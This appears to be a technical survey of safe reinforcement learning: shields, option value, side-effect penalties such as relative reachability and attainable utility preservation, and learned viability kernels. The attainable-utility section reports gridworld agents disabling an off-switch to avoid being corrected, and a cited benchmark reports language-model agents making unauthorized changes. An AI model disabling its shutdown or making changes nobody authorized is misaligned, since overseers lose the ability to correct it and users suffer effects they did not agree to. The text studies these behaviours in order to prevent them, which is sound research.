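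Later research has therefore turned to shields that limit the probability of failure. The usual model is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which corresponds to the stochastic problems described earlier, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) is an example. Limiting the risk of each action separately is not enough, because small risks add up. These shields also need a model, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns one.

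### Learning when to use a shield

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) studies an agent that has a shield but must learn when to use it. Its algorithm, Q-SCC, splits each decision in two. A regular controller pursues the task, and an emergency controller tries to keep the agent in the safe set.

The emergency controller maximizes Λ, the factor by which the probability of survival is multiplied at each step in the long run, and does not use a reward for the task. In the fishery with bad years, for example, the chance that a stock of 3 survives falls by 10 percent a year after the first two years, so Λ is 0.9. If a policy can stay safe forever, Λ is 1. The emergency controller's design assumes that the regular controller will take the most dangerous action, so its protection does not depend on the regular controller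 acting safely. The regular controller then minimizes the average cost of the task, using transition probabilities adjusted for long-run survival.

Lin and colleagues tested this in two simulated environments. GridWorld is a 5 by 5 board with a wall of three hazardous cells between the start and the goal. The agent chooses a direction and one of two modes. In normal mode it moves in the chosen direction 70 percent of the time, and otherwise slips sideways or backwards or stays put. In shield mode it moves as intended only 60 percent of the time, but it stays put whenever it would have entered a hazard. CarGoal is a simplified version of a driving task with eight overlapping hazards. Its model has one unsafe state and 169 safe states, each of which combines a position, a heading and a speed.

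They compared Q-SCC with two earlier methods that had the same modes available: RCRL, which learns a safety function and weighs safety against reward, and RESPO, which estimates the probability of a future violation. They trained each method for 150,000 steps in GridWorld and 300,000 in CarGoal, with 100 random seeds. They then switched off random exploration and calculated each policy's chances of reaching the goal or a hazard within 60 decisions. In both environments, Q-SCC had zero probability of entering a hazard and a substantial probability of reaching the goal. RCRL and RESPO were less likely to reach the goal and had a high probability of entering a hazard.

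The shield accounts for much of this result. An agent that always uses it can't enter a hazard, and the only drawback is slower progress. In GridWorld, the agent has to pass one end of the wall, where it has about a 12 percent chance of slipping into a hazard in normal mode. The comparison therefore tests whether each method learns to turn on the shield, not whether it can find a safe route without one. Q-SCC reliably learns to turn it on. Whoever programs the shield also has to know which moves lead into a hazard, so a model is still needed.

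The zero also applies only after training. During training, the agent picks its mode at random 10 percent of the time, so even after it has learned to prefer the shield, it turns the shield off in about one step in twenty. Lin and colleagues prove that the policy the emergency controller converges to is safe, provided that some emergency policy is safe whatever the regular controller does. They also assume that the agent can get from any safe state to any other without leaving the safe set. This assumption holds in GridWorld but not in CarGoal, so the proof does not cover the CarGoal result.

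## Keeping options open when future rewards are unknown

A shield works only if someone can list the hazardous states in advance, and often nobody can. A town that floods a valley may learn years later what used to grow there. A programmer who tells a robot to carry a box across a room will not think of every object the robot could break on the way. People can still try to keep many options open, hoping they include the ones people turn out to want. Economists analysed this idea in the 1970s, and computer scientists began turning it into formulas for reinforcement learning in 2018.

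### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a piece of wild land when development is permanent but preserving the land leaves the option to develop it later. If better information will arrive before that later choice, an analyst who simply replaces unknown benefits with their averages will recommend too much development.

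Suppose a town can flood a valley for a reservoir now or decide in ten years. Flooding now yields 2 units of benefit in the first ten years and 10 units afterwards. The untouched valley yields nothing in the first ten years. After that it is worth 16 units if a plant that grows there proves medically useful and 0 if it does not. The two cases are equally likely, and the town will know in ten years which is true.

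If the town has to choose between flooding the valley now and never flooding it, flooding is better, because it yields 12 units and never flooding yields an average of 8. But a town that waits can keep the valley if the plant is useful, which yields 16 units, and flood it otherwise, which yields 10. Waiting yields an average of 13 units, so it is the best choice.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, splits the value of waiting into two parts. Even if the town learned nothing, it could flood the valley later and get 10 units instead of 8. These 2 units are the "simple option value". Learning about the plant raises the average from 10 to 13, and this gain of 3 units is the "quasi-option value". The town should flood now only if the advantage of flooding now over never flooding, 4 units, exceeds the sum of these two values, 5 units. Writers on investment use "option value" for a different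 quantity, the gain over the best now-or-never choice. Here that gain is only 1 unit (13 against 12), so using it in the same rule would be a mistake.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimated the quasi-option value of a mountain habitat in Mexico where a perennial wild relative of corn grows. In their partly hypothetical calculation, expected future benefits were $3.1 billion with development and $0.76 billion with preservation, but the quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion. Development would therefore be worthwhile only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

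Fisher and Hanemann assume that people learn about the land whether or not they develop it. If development itself supplied the information, the case for waiting would be weaker. Preservation can also involve irreversible choices. The OECD points out that spending on a policy may be irreversible, for example when it pays for equipment that has only one use.

The town does not need to know today what the valley is worth, but it does need to know the possible values and their probabilities. Quasi-option value therefore shows how to use uncertain reward estimates, but still requires them.

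### Preferring a larger set of options

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, started from choices between sets of options. A person chooses a set now and will later pick one option from it. Kreps assumed that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets. People who are sure of their future tastes value a set only for its best option, so adding a worse one gains them nothing. Kreps also allowed for people who strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone, and showed that they behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. One can write the value of a set A as

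U(A) = Σₛ max u(s, y), with the maximum over all options y in A,

where s runs over the possible future tastes and u(s, y) is what option y is worth to someone with taste s.

Suppose a village may come to care about either fishing or tourism. Fishing would be worth 3 units if the village came to care about it, tourism would be worth 2 if the village came to care about that instead, and each would be worth nothing under the other taste. A harbour fit only for fishing has a value of 3, one fit only for tourism has a value of 2, and one fit for both has a value of 5.

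If each option is worth 1 unit under exactly one taste and nothing under the others, U(A) is the number of options in A. Counting options is therefore also a valuation, one that treats all options as equally important and none as a substitute for another.

### Relative reachability

In reinforcement learning, the reward for a task usually omits almost everything the designer wants the agent to leave alone. A robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. Researchers call such unnecessary damage a *side effect*. Recoverable exploration discourages side effects by keeping a way back to the starting state, but some tasks are irreversible. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and once they are broken, a rule about returning to the start can't distinguish that necessary change from unnecessary damage such as a kitchen fire.

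Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that grows with the damage. The agent receives the task reward minus β times

d(x; b) = (1/N) Σ max{ R(b, y) − R(x, y), 0 }, summed over all N states y.

Here x is the current state and b is the *baseline*, the state it is compared with. R(x, y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y. It is the highest achievable average of γᵏ, where k is the number of steps the agent needs, so it is 1 if x and y are the same state and 0 if y is unreachable. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Its weight β should be large enough that the agent avoids breaking the vase, but small enough that it can still make the omelette.

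The result depends heavily on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in gridworlds, small boards on which the agent moves one square at a time:

| Baseline | Sushi: a diner will eat a dish on a conveyor belt | Vase: a vase will fall off the belt unless the agent removes it | Box: a box blocks the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | takes the dish away | saves the vase | pushes the box aside |
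| The present state if the agent had never acted | leaves the dish | saves the vase, then puts it back | pushes the box aside |
| The present state if the agent had skipped its last action | leaves the dish | saves the vase | pushes the box aside |

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent *interferes* by preventing the dish from being eaten, because eating it makes states with an intact dish unreachable. If the baseline is complete inaction, the agent *offsets* its own useful work. The vase would have broken without the agent, so every moment it stays intact counts as a deviation. After collecting its reward, the agent lets the vase break to reduce the penalty.

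The *stepwise* baseline, which skips only the agent's last action, avoids both problems in these tests. But if the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it is broken in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also compare how the actual and baseline states would develop if the agent did nothing from then on. This does not help when doing nothing is disastrous. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes with or without spilling coffee in the car, so the spill adds no penalty.

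The box tests whether the penalty distinguishes degrees of damage. Any push makes the starting state unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. A penalty based only on returning to the baseline therefore cannot discourage the agent from pushing the box into a corner, where it stays forever. Relative reachability can, because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

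For every penalty and environment, Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight β that gave the best score on a measure, hidden from the agent, of the desired behaviour. The tests therefore show that a suitable weight exists, but not that someone who cannot define the desired behaviour would find it.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states by goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions besides the one for the task, and the agent learns how well it could pursue each of them. Let Qᵢ(x, a) be the total auxiliary reward i that the agent can still collect after action a in state x, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

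r(x, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(x, a) − Qᵢ(x, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(x, ∅).

The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, provided all of them are positive.

The auxiliary goals need not resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects. They say this works because one event can affect the ability to pursue many different goals. For example, a crate stuck in a corner hinders every goal that involves moving it.

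The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. If operators are about to switch an agent off to correct a mistake, the agent can pursue all its auxiliary goals better by disabling the off-switch than by being switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Penalizing gains also makes the agent avoid improvements, a drawback that Krakovna and colleagues noted. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism (2025)* uses the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative effects.

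Turner and colleagues tested agents on five gridworlds:

| Agent | Crate pushed into a corner | Person bumped into | Off-switch disabled | Vase rescued, then put back | Pallet stopped on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Relative reachability, complete inaction as baseline | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Attainable utility, without a model | no | no | yes | no | no |
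| Attainable utility, with a model | no | no | no | no | no |

The agent without a model disables the switch because it compares acting with doing nothing for only one step. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now seems to make little difference. With a discount factor of 0.996 and a goal worth 1 unit for every step the agent stays on, the unscaled penalty is 1 when it should be 250. The agent with a model compares acting with doing nothing for several steps.

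The comparison with relative reachability mostly tests the choice of baseline and the choice of how to treat gains. Turner and colleagues themselves expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses the same two choices.

They suggest starting with a large λ and reducing it until the agent does something useful. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and makes every auxiliary goal unreachable, so the agent earns 1 − λ for finishing and never finishes if λ is above 1.

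### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

Two years after relative reachability, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave the idea a firmer justification. Side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment afterwards. The agent therefore receives an additional reward of

β D(x) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(x), with Vᵢ(x) = E[γ^Nᵢ(x)].

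Task i is to reach a particular goal state. F(i) is the task's probability, and Nᵢ(x) is the number of steps the agent needs to reach that state from x. D(x) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the experiments, all goal states were equally likely.

This reward again gives the agent a reason to take food from a diner, since a later task might involve the food. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the beginning. It is now in state b, and the value of task i becomes

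Vᵢ(x, b) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(x), Nᵢ(b))].

The real agent gets credit for a later task only to the extent that the second agent could do it too. In a deterministic environment, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline.

It also makes it possible to prove that the reward gives no *incentive to interfere*. Krakovna and colleagues say a reward gives this incentive if an agent with no task could earn more of it by departing from the baseline policy. The larger of two numbers of steps is never below Nᵢ(b), so no policy can earn more than the baseline policy does. The proof covers only deterministic environments. If a visitor knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time, the agent should not stop the visitor, but it should also not break the vase itself the other 90 percent of the time. This requires knowing what the visitor would have done each time, and Krakovna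 and colleagues do not know how to implement it outside a simulation.

They counted unwanted actions per episode after training:

| Additional reward | Sushi taken away | Vase in the path broken | Box pushed into a corner | Boxes stuck while collecting two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
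| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

With three coins and three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and the network left an average of 1.04 boxes stuck. The perfect scores therefore come only from very small environments.

The 2020 work also rejects the stepwise baseline that the 2018 work had recommended. Suppose an agent must open a door to go shopping, and the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise penalty applies when the agent opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. It would have a reason if the baseline started at the beginning, when the door was shut.

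But such a baseline can make the agent put a rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is intact, not only for the rescue. The designer must therefore specify which effects belong to the task.

Sometimes the likely future tasks are known. *Anticipatory Planning (2023)* describes a block-sorting robot that considers the expected effort of future tasks. The robot avoids putting a block where another will soon have to go, even if this takes slightly more effort now.

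### One river, three answers

A river has six possible future uses: swimming, salmon fishing, irrigation, bird-watching, barge traffic and a ferry. It is silting up, and if the authorities do nothing, it will become too shallow for barges and the ferry. Dredging would preserve all six uses. A weir would keep the river deep enough for barges, but it would block the salmon and the ferry.

Suppose each use counts as one goal, and ignore discounting and scaling. For the penalties a low number is best, and for the rewards a high one:

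| | Do nothing | Dredge | Build the weir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, penalty compared with today | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Relative reachability, penalty compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attainable utility, penalty | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Future tasks without baseline, reward | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Future tasks with baseline, reward | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Dredging ranks first if the comparison is with today, or if the future-tasks method has no baseline. Attainable utility ranks doing nothing first and rates dredging as badly as the weir, because both change two uses. The other two methods rate dredging and doing nothing equally. Without a baseline, the future-tasks method also does not account for the weir replacing salmon fishing with barge traffic, because four uses remain either way.

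The right answer depends on why the river is silting up. Dredging helps if nobody wants the silt, but it is interference if people upstream are deliberately restoring a marsh. The sushi and the vase both travel along a belt towards their destruction, and they too differ in what people want for them. The agent learns what people want only from the task reward.

### Many options or no failure

A viable policy can destroy most options, and a policy that preserves options can preserve the ability to fail. The fishery shows both. Suppose all years are ordinary, the stock is 5, and the baseline is a harvest of 1, since the fishers cannot harvest nothing. Ignoring discounting, relative reachability gives:

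| Harvest | Next year's stock | Stocks reachable from there | Penalty | Viability-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 4 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 1/6 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 2/6 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0, 1 | 3/6 | no |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4/6 | no |

Viability theory permits a harvest of 3, although that harvest permanently rules out stocks of 4 and 5. Relative reachability penalizes it, but the penalty rises by the same amount from a harvest of 2 to 3 as from 3 to 4, even though only the step from 3 to 4 dooms the fishery. If the fishers weigh this year's catch against the penalty, each additional unit of fish adds β/6 to the penalty. They take everything if β is below 6 and only 1 unit if it is above 6. No value of β makes a harvest of 3 better than both taking everything and taking 1 unit.

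Suppose instead that the fishers scrap their larger boats and can never again take more than 1 unit a year. The stock stays at 5 and nobody can empty the sea. But stocks 0, 1, 3 and 4 are now unreachable, so if only stock levels count, the penalty is 4/6, the same as for emptying the sea at once.

Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that some states should count more than others, with weights that an agent could learn from human feedback. If the penalty for losing stock 3 equals 5 units of catch, and the penalty for losing any other stock is half a unit, a harvest of 3 becomes the best choice. One could also give an empty sea a weight of zero, so that ruling it out carries no penalty. But whoever sets these weights has to know that stock 3 is vital and that an empty sea is worthless, which is close to listing the failure states.

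### What someone still has to supply

All these methods need to know or learn which actions lead to which states. They differ in what else they require:

| Method | Further information |
|---|---|
| Quasi-option value | the possible benefits of each choice, their probabilities, and what people will learn before the next decision |
| Kreps's theorem | a person's preferences between sets of options |
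| Relative reachability | a task reward, a baseline and the weight β |
| Attainable utility preservation | a task reward, an action that counts as doing nothing, auxiliary goals (which can be random) and the weight λ |
| Future tasks | a task reward, the probabilities of later tasks, a baseline policy and the weight β |
| Viability | the acceptable states |

The three reinforcement-learning methods correct an incomplete reward function, so they still need one to start from. Under attainable utility preservation, for example, an agent with no task reward can avoid any penalty by always doing nothing.

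Recent work has tried to make the choice of weight less arbitrary. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight (2026)* builds on attainable utility preservation but allows any scoring function in place of the auxiliary Q-values. It adjusts the weight λ while the agent is in use, with a guaranteed limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This requires someone to recognize undesirable outcomes when they occur, but doesn't require anyone to predict them.

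Side effects remain common in current systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough (2026)* tested language-model agents that use software tools for office work, and found that 12.8 percent of successful runs had side effects the user had not authorized. The rate was about twice as high for tasks that involved several connected tools or interdependent data. The benchmark compares each action with a set of permitted changes, which someone has to specify for every task. It does not measure whether the agents keep options open.

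## Learning the viable set from data, from 2019

The set recursion needs a transition function and enough memory to store every state, and often one or both are missing. An engineer may have hours of recordings of a robot but no accurate model of how it falls. Even with a model, grids can handle only about five continuous state variables, according to *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021). A humanoid robot has dozens. Since 2019, researchers have therefore used neural networks to estimate the viable set from recorded or simulated transitions.

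### A safety equation with a discount

Over an unlimited period, and without disturbances, the safety value S from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability satisfies

S(x) = min{ g(x), maxₐ S(x′) },

where g is again positive only in acceptable states, and S is positive only where the controller can avoid failure. It seems natural to start with any guess for S and repeatedly replace it with the right-hand side. But the equation can have several solutions. In the fishery in ordinary years, let g be 1 for every living stock and −1 for an empty sea. The correct solution gives 1 to stocks 3, 4 and 5, and −1 to the others. Giving −1 to every stock also satisfies the equation. A stock of 3 can stay at 3, so its value depends on itself, and nothing contradicts the guess that it is doomed. A program that starts from this guess never corrects it. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) name the lack of a unique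 solution as a general obstacle to learning safety values.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, removed the obstacle with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

S(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), maxₐ S(x′) }.

One can read γ as the probability that the process continues. With probability 1 − γ it ends now, and then only the current value of g counts. At γ = 0.9, the guess that every stock is doomed no longer satisfies the equation. The value of stock 3 rises from −1 to −0.8 in the first round, to −0.62 in the second, and converges to 1.

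The discount works because it makes the calculation a *contraction*, meaning each round brings any two guesses closer together. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the best values available after the next step also differ by at most d. Taking the minimum with the same g can't increase the difference, and multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γd. All guesses therefore approach a single solution. At γ = 0.9, the largest error falls to a tenth within 22 rounds. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that learning from one step at a time needs this property to guarantee convergence.

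An agent without a model can apply the equation to each transition it observes:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α [ (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′) } − Q(x, a) ].

This is Q-learning with a minimum in place of a sum. Fisac and colleagues compared the results with exact and numerical solutions where available, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

### How the discount changes the answer

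The discounted value no longer has quite the same meaning. Suppose a state is doomed, with g equal to 1 for the next n steps and −1 from then on. Its true safety value is −1, but the discounted equation gives 1 − 2γⁿ:

| Steps until failure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.98 | −0.998 |
| 5 | −0.18 | −0.90 | −0.990 |
| 10 | 0.30 | −0.81 | −0.980 |
| 50 | 0.99 | −0.21 | −0.902 |
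| 100 | 1.00 | 0.27 | −0.810 |

At γ = 0.9, a doomed state looks safe if failure is seven or more steps away. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is 69 steps. An exact solution can accept doomed states but never rejects viable ones, because the equation mixes the lowest future value of g with the present value, which is never lower.

The usual response is to raise γ towards 1 during training. This slows convergence: reducing the error to a tenth takes 230 rounds at γ = 0.99, compared with 22 at γ = 0.9. One could also move the dividing line from 0 to just below 1, but at γ = 0.9 a network would then have to distinguish 0.99 from 1 to detect a failure 50 steps away.

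Hsu and colleagues instead ask whether the system can reach a target without failing on the way, which makes the error from discounting a safe one. Discounting amounts to assuming that the process may end at any moment, so a distant target counts for less and the answer is too pessimistic. At γ = 0.9, with values of 1 and −1 as before, their equation rejects a state seven steps from the target even if the way there is completely safe.

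*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the 2019 discount as ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) is among several attempts to combine convergence with the original meaning. But even if the exact value has the correct sign, a small error in the network can reverse it when distant failures barely affect the value. For example, if a failure n steps away contributes only γⁿ, a failure 50 steps away contributes about 0.005 at γ = 0.9.

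### Monotone Viability Learning

In November 2026, Wang and Zhang published a method that returns to the set recursion and uses no discounting. It replaces each round of the recursion with a yes-or-no classification learned from recordings, and the program never acts during training.

In round 0, the program treats every state that does not violate the safety rules as viable. In each later round, it labels a recorded transition positive if the transition had no violations and the next state was viable in the previous round, and negative otherwise. A neural network then learns to predict the probability of a positive label for each state. The program treats a state as viable if this probability is at least a threshold, which was 0.1 in the experiments. The labels are always 0 or 1, so a failure 50 steps away counts as much as an imminent one.

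The threshold has to be low because a state is viable if even one action works, and the recordings contain both good and bad actions. To help the network detect rare successes, Wang and Zhang give positive examples 199 times the weight of negative ones. This turns a true probability of 0.1 into a network output of about 0.96. They use a second set of recordings to correct for the weighting before the program applies the threshold.

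Suppose the recordings come from fishers who choose every possible harvest equally often, and all years are ordinary. The table gives the share of positive labels for each stock. A dash means that the program has already removed the stock:

| Stock | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3, threshold 0.1 | Round 3, threshold 0.35 | Round 4, threshold 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
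| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | – |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the program finds the correct kernel, {3, 4, 5}, which then stays the same. With a threshold of 0.35, it wrongly removes stock 3 in round 2. Harvests that lead to stock 3 then count as failures, so the program removes stock 4 in round 3 and stock 5 in round 4, leaving the set empty.

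Within the recursion, wrongly excluding a state is worse than wrongly keeping one, because the program never readmits a state and each exclusion removes support from the states that lead to it. The program can still remove a wrongly kept state in a later round. To limit wrong exclusions, the program in round k keeps any recorded state that was followed by at least k violation-free steps, whatever the network predicts. For someone who uses the final set, however, the dangerous error is wrongly keeping a state, because a doomed state left in the set looks safe.

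Once the set has stopped shrinking, two more networks estimate the probability that each action leads safely into it, and the program uses the lower estimate. A separate policy imitates recordings with high rewards and few violations. The program carries out the policy's action if its estimated probability of being safe is at least 0.99. Otherwise it compares ten candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. This action need not meet the 0.99 threshold, so the program can act even when it has found no action that does.

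### When the learned set is correct

Wang and Zhang prove that their method finds a correct set under certain conditions. Let C be a set of acceptable states, and suppose that in every state of C, at least a share α of the recorded behaviour keeps the system in C without a violation. Suppose also that in each round the estimated probabilities are at most ε₋ too low and at most ε₊ too high. If the threshold p satisfies

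ε₊ < p ≤ α − ε₋,

then the learned set always contains C and never contains a state that the exact recursion has already removed. In the limit, it lies between C and the viability kernel. If the condition on the recordings holds for the whole kernel, the method recovers the kernel exactly.

In the fishery, α is one third for the kernel. With a threshold of 0.1, the estimates can be up to 0.23 too low but must be less than 0.1 too high. A threshold of 0.35 breaks the condition even if every estimate is perfect.

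The theorem also needs the assumptions for the exact recursion, such as a closed acceptable set and a compact set of actions, as well as deterministic transitions. If 10 percent of years are bad, a harvest of 1 from a stock of 3 leads back to 3 nine times out of ten. The share of positive labels stays well above 0.1, so the program keeps stocks 3, 4 and 5, although none of them is safe forever. The 2017 definition of avoidability has the same weakness, since one lucky outcome is enough to satisfy it. The test of individual actions helps, because a harvest with a 90 percent chance of success does not reach 0.99.

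The result also depends on the behaviour recorded. If the fishers always took more than 1 unit from a stock of 3, the recordings contain no evidence that a stock of 3 can last, and the program removes that state. Wang and Zhang therefore promise to recover only the viable states that the recorded behaviour supports.

### A simple car and 17 simulated tasks

To measure accuracy, Wang and Zhang used a Dubins car, a standard model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car must avoid a round obstacle. It has only three state variables, two for position and one for heading, so they could compute a reference solution on a grid of about 331,000 points. They trained their method on 200,000 transitions and compared it with FISOR, which learns from the same transitions with discounted updates, and FVI, which is given the car's equations of motion.

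| Method | Non-viable states called viable | Viable states called non-viable | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone Viability Learning | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 50 minutes |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |

Monotone Viability Learning came close to the reference without using the equations of motion. FISOR was the only method that never classified a non-viable state as viable, so it would be the safest choice if excluding some viable states were acceptable. An exact solution of the discounted equation could not have excluded viable states, so FISOR probably excludes them because of how it learns.

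The car is an easy test of long-term safety because an unavoidable collision happens soon, and the recursion needed only 20 to 23 rounds. A slow decline, such as that of an overfished stock, could take many more rounds, each of which could introduce error.

The second test covered 17 simulated tasks, eight with robots that run or circle and nine with cars in traffic. Violations such as leaving the permitted area, speeding or colliding add to a cost, with a limit of 10 points per run. The costs below are fractions of this limit, so 1 is exactly at the limit. The table includes four of the six methods that Wang and Zhang used for comparison:

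| Method | Reward, robots | Cost, robots | Reward, driving | Cost, driving | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone Viability Learning | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 17 |
| GSCO (restricts departures from recorded behaviour) | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 17 |
| FISOR | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 16 |
| LSPC (builds safety constraints into the policy) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 | 9 |
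| BCQL (weighs cost against reward) | 0.57 | 1.71 | 0.64 | 4.37 | 2 |

Monotone Viability Learning had the lowest average cost of the seven methods in both groups, partly because of its safety test. On the robot tasks, the imitating policy alone earned more reward, but its cost was close to the limit. Always choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost did worse than the full method on both reward and cost.

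But an agent can stay within the limit on average and still fail in some runs. If it causes no violations in 19 runs and 200 points of cost in the twentieth, its average is 10, which is just acceptable. Monotone Viability Learning did far better than that, but its cost was above zero on 12 of the 17 tasks. On the worst, in which a car drives in circles, it averaged about 1.1 points per run. The method's formal goal is a cost of exactly zero, which it met on the other five tasks, at least to two decimal places.

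### One value for safety and the task

Monotone Viability Learning first learns which states are viable and then filters the actions of a separate policy. Rao and colleagues object that a filter intervenes abruptly if the policy keeps heading for the boundary. Their unified Bellman operator, published in October 2026, combines safety and the task in a single value:

Q(x, a, b) = (1 − γ) min{ r, g } + γ min{ r + E[V(x′)], Y(x, a, b) }.

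Here b is a disturbance chosen by an opponent, r is the task reward, and V(x′) is the best value of Q the agent can secure in the next state against the worst disturbance. Y is the safety value of the agent's current policy, calculated with the discounted safety equation. It acts as a cap, so a large reward can't make up for a future failure.

In the fishery without disturbances, let r be the catch, γ be 0.9, and g be 11 for a living stock and −11 for an empty sea. From a stock of 3, the value is 10 for harvesting 1 unit, −6.0 for harvesting 2, and −7.6 for harvesting 3. Even if harvesting all 3 earned a reward of 100, its value would be only −6.8, whereas under the standard method that reward would justify emptying the sea.

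The scale of g matters. If g were 1 instead of 11, the cap would also cut off the rewards of safe policies, and the agent could no longer tell which of them is best. For a finite system, Rao and colleagues show that multiplying g by

(2 − γ) R / ((1 − γ) δ)

is enough, where R is the largest reward per step and δ is the smallest safety value among the safe policies before scaling. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.1, the factor is 1,010. Rao and colleagues warn that such large factors can make learning unstable, so in practice one has to find a suitable factor by trial and error.

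The two values depend on each other. Y evaluates the policy that follows from Q, and a tiny change in Q can switch the policy and change Y abruptly, so the combined calculation is not known to be a contraction. Rao and colleagues let the agent learn Y quickly and Q slowly, and analyse the result with differential inclusions. They prove that if Q comes close enough to a function whose policy takes only viability-preserving actions, it converges to such functions. If the scale for g is large enough and learning settles in this region, the policy also earns the highest reward possible without leaving the viability kernel.

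The proof covers only finite systems and doesn't cover failures before learning converges. It also assumes that Y is clearly negative for every action that could leave the kernel under some disturbance. Discounting can break this assumption. If failure follows only after many steps, or if the action has only a small probability of leaving the kernel, Y can be positive even though the action is unsafe.

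For larger problems, Rao and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks and called the resulting program JointSAC. They tested it in 11 simulated environments, mostly walking robots with speed limits, while an opponent disturbed the robot. Each method had 1,500 test runs per environment after training:

| Method | Environments with an average cost of 0.00 | Highest average cost |
|---|---|---|
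| JointSAC | 7 | 0.03 |
| Separate safety filter | 7 | 0.35 |
| PCPO | 2 | 1.00 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2 | 17.06 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 152.87 |

The last three methods limit the average cost instead of treating each failure as unacceptable. The separate filter was nearly as safe as JointSAC in most environments, but it earned less reward in 10 of the 11. This supports the argument for combining the two goals. If each failure costs 1 point, an average cost of 0.03 means about 45 failures in 1,500 runs. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks break the strict guarantee.

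### Fewer failures during training

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, April 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method intended to prevent failures during training by letting the agent practise in a model it has learned from data. The method starts with some recorded transitions and a list of failure states, but without the true transition function or a known safe policy.

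The method is meant to find what Eisele and colleagues call a finite-horizon viability kernel, which is essentially the stochastic viability kernel of Doyen and De Lara. Eisele and colleagues limit the horizon because the disturbances they consider can be arbitrarily large.

A learned model can be wrong where it has little data. The method therefore trains several models and checks how much their predictions differ. If they differ too much for an action, the method treats that action as a failure, even though it might be harmless, so the agent has to avoid it as it would a known danger.

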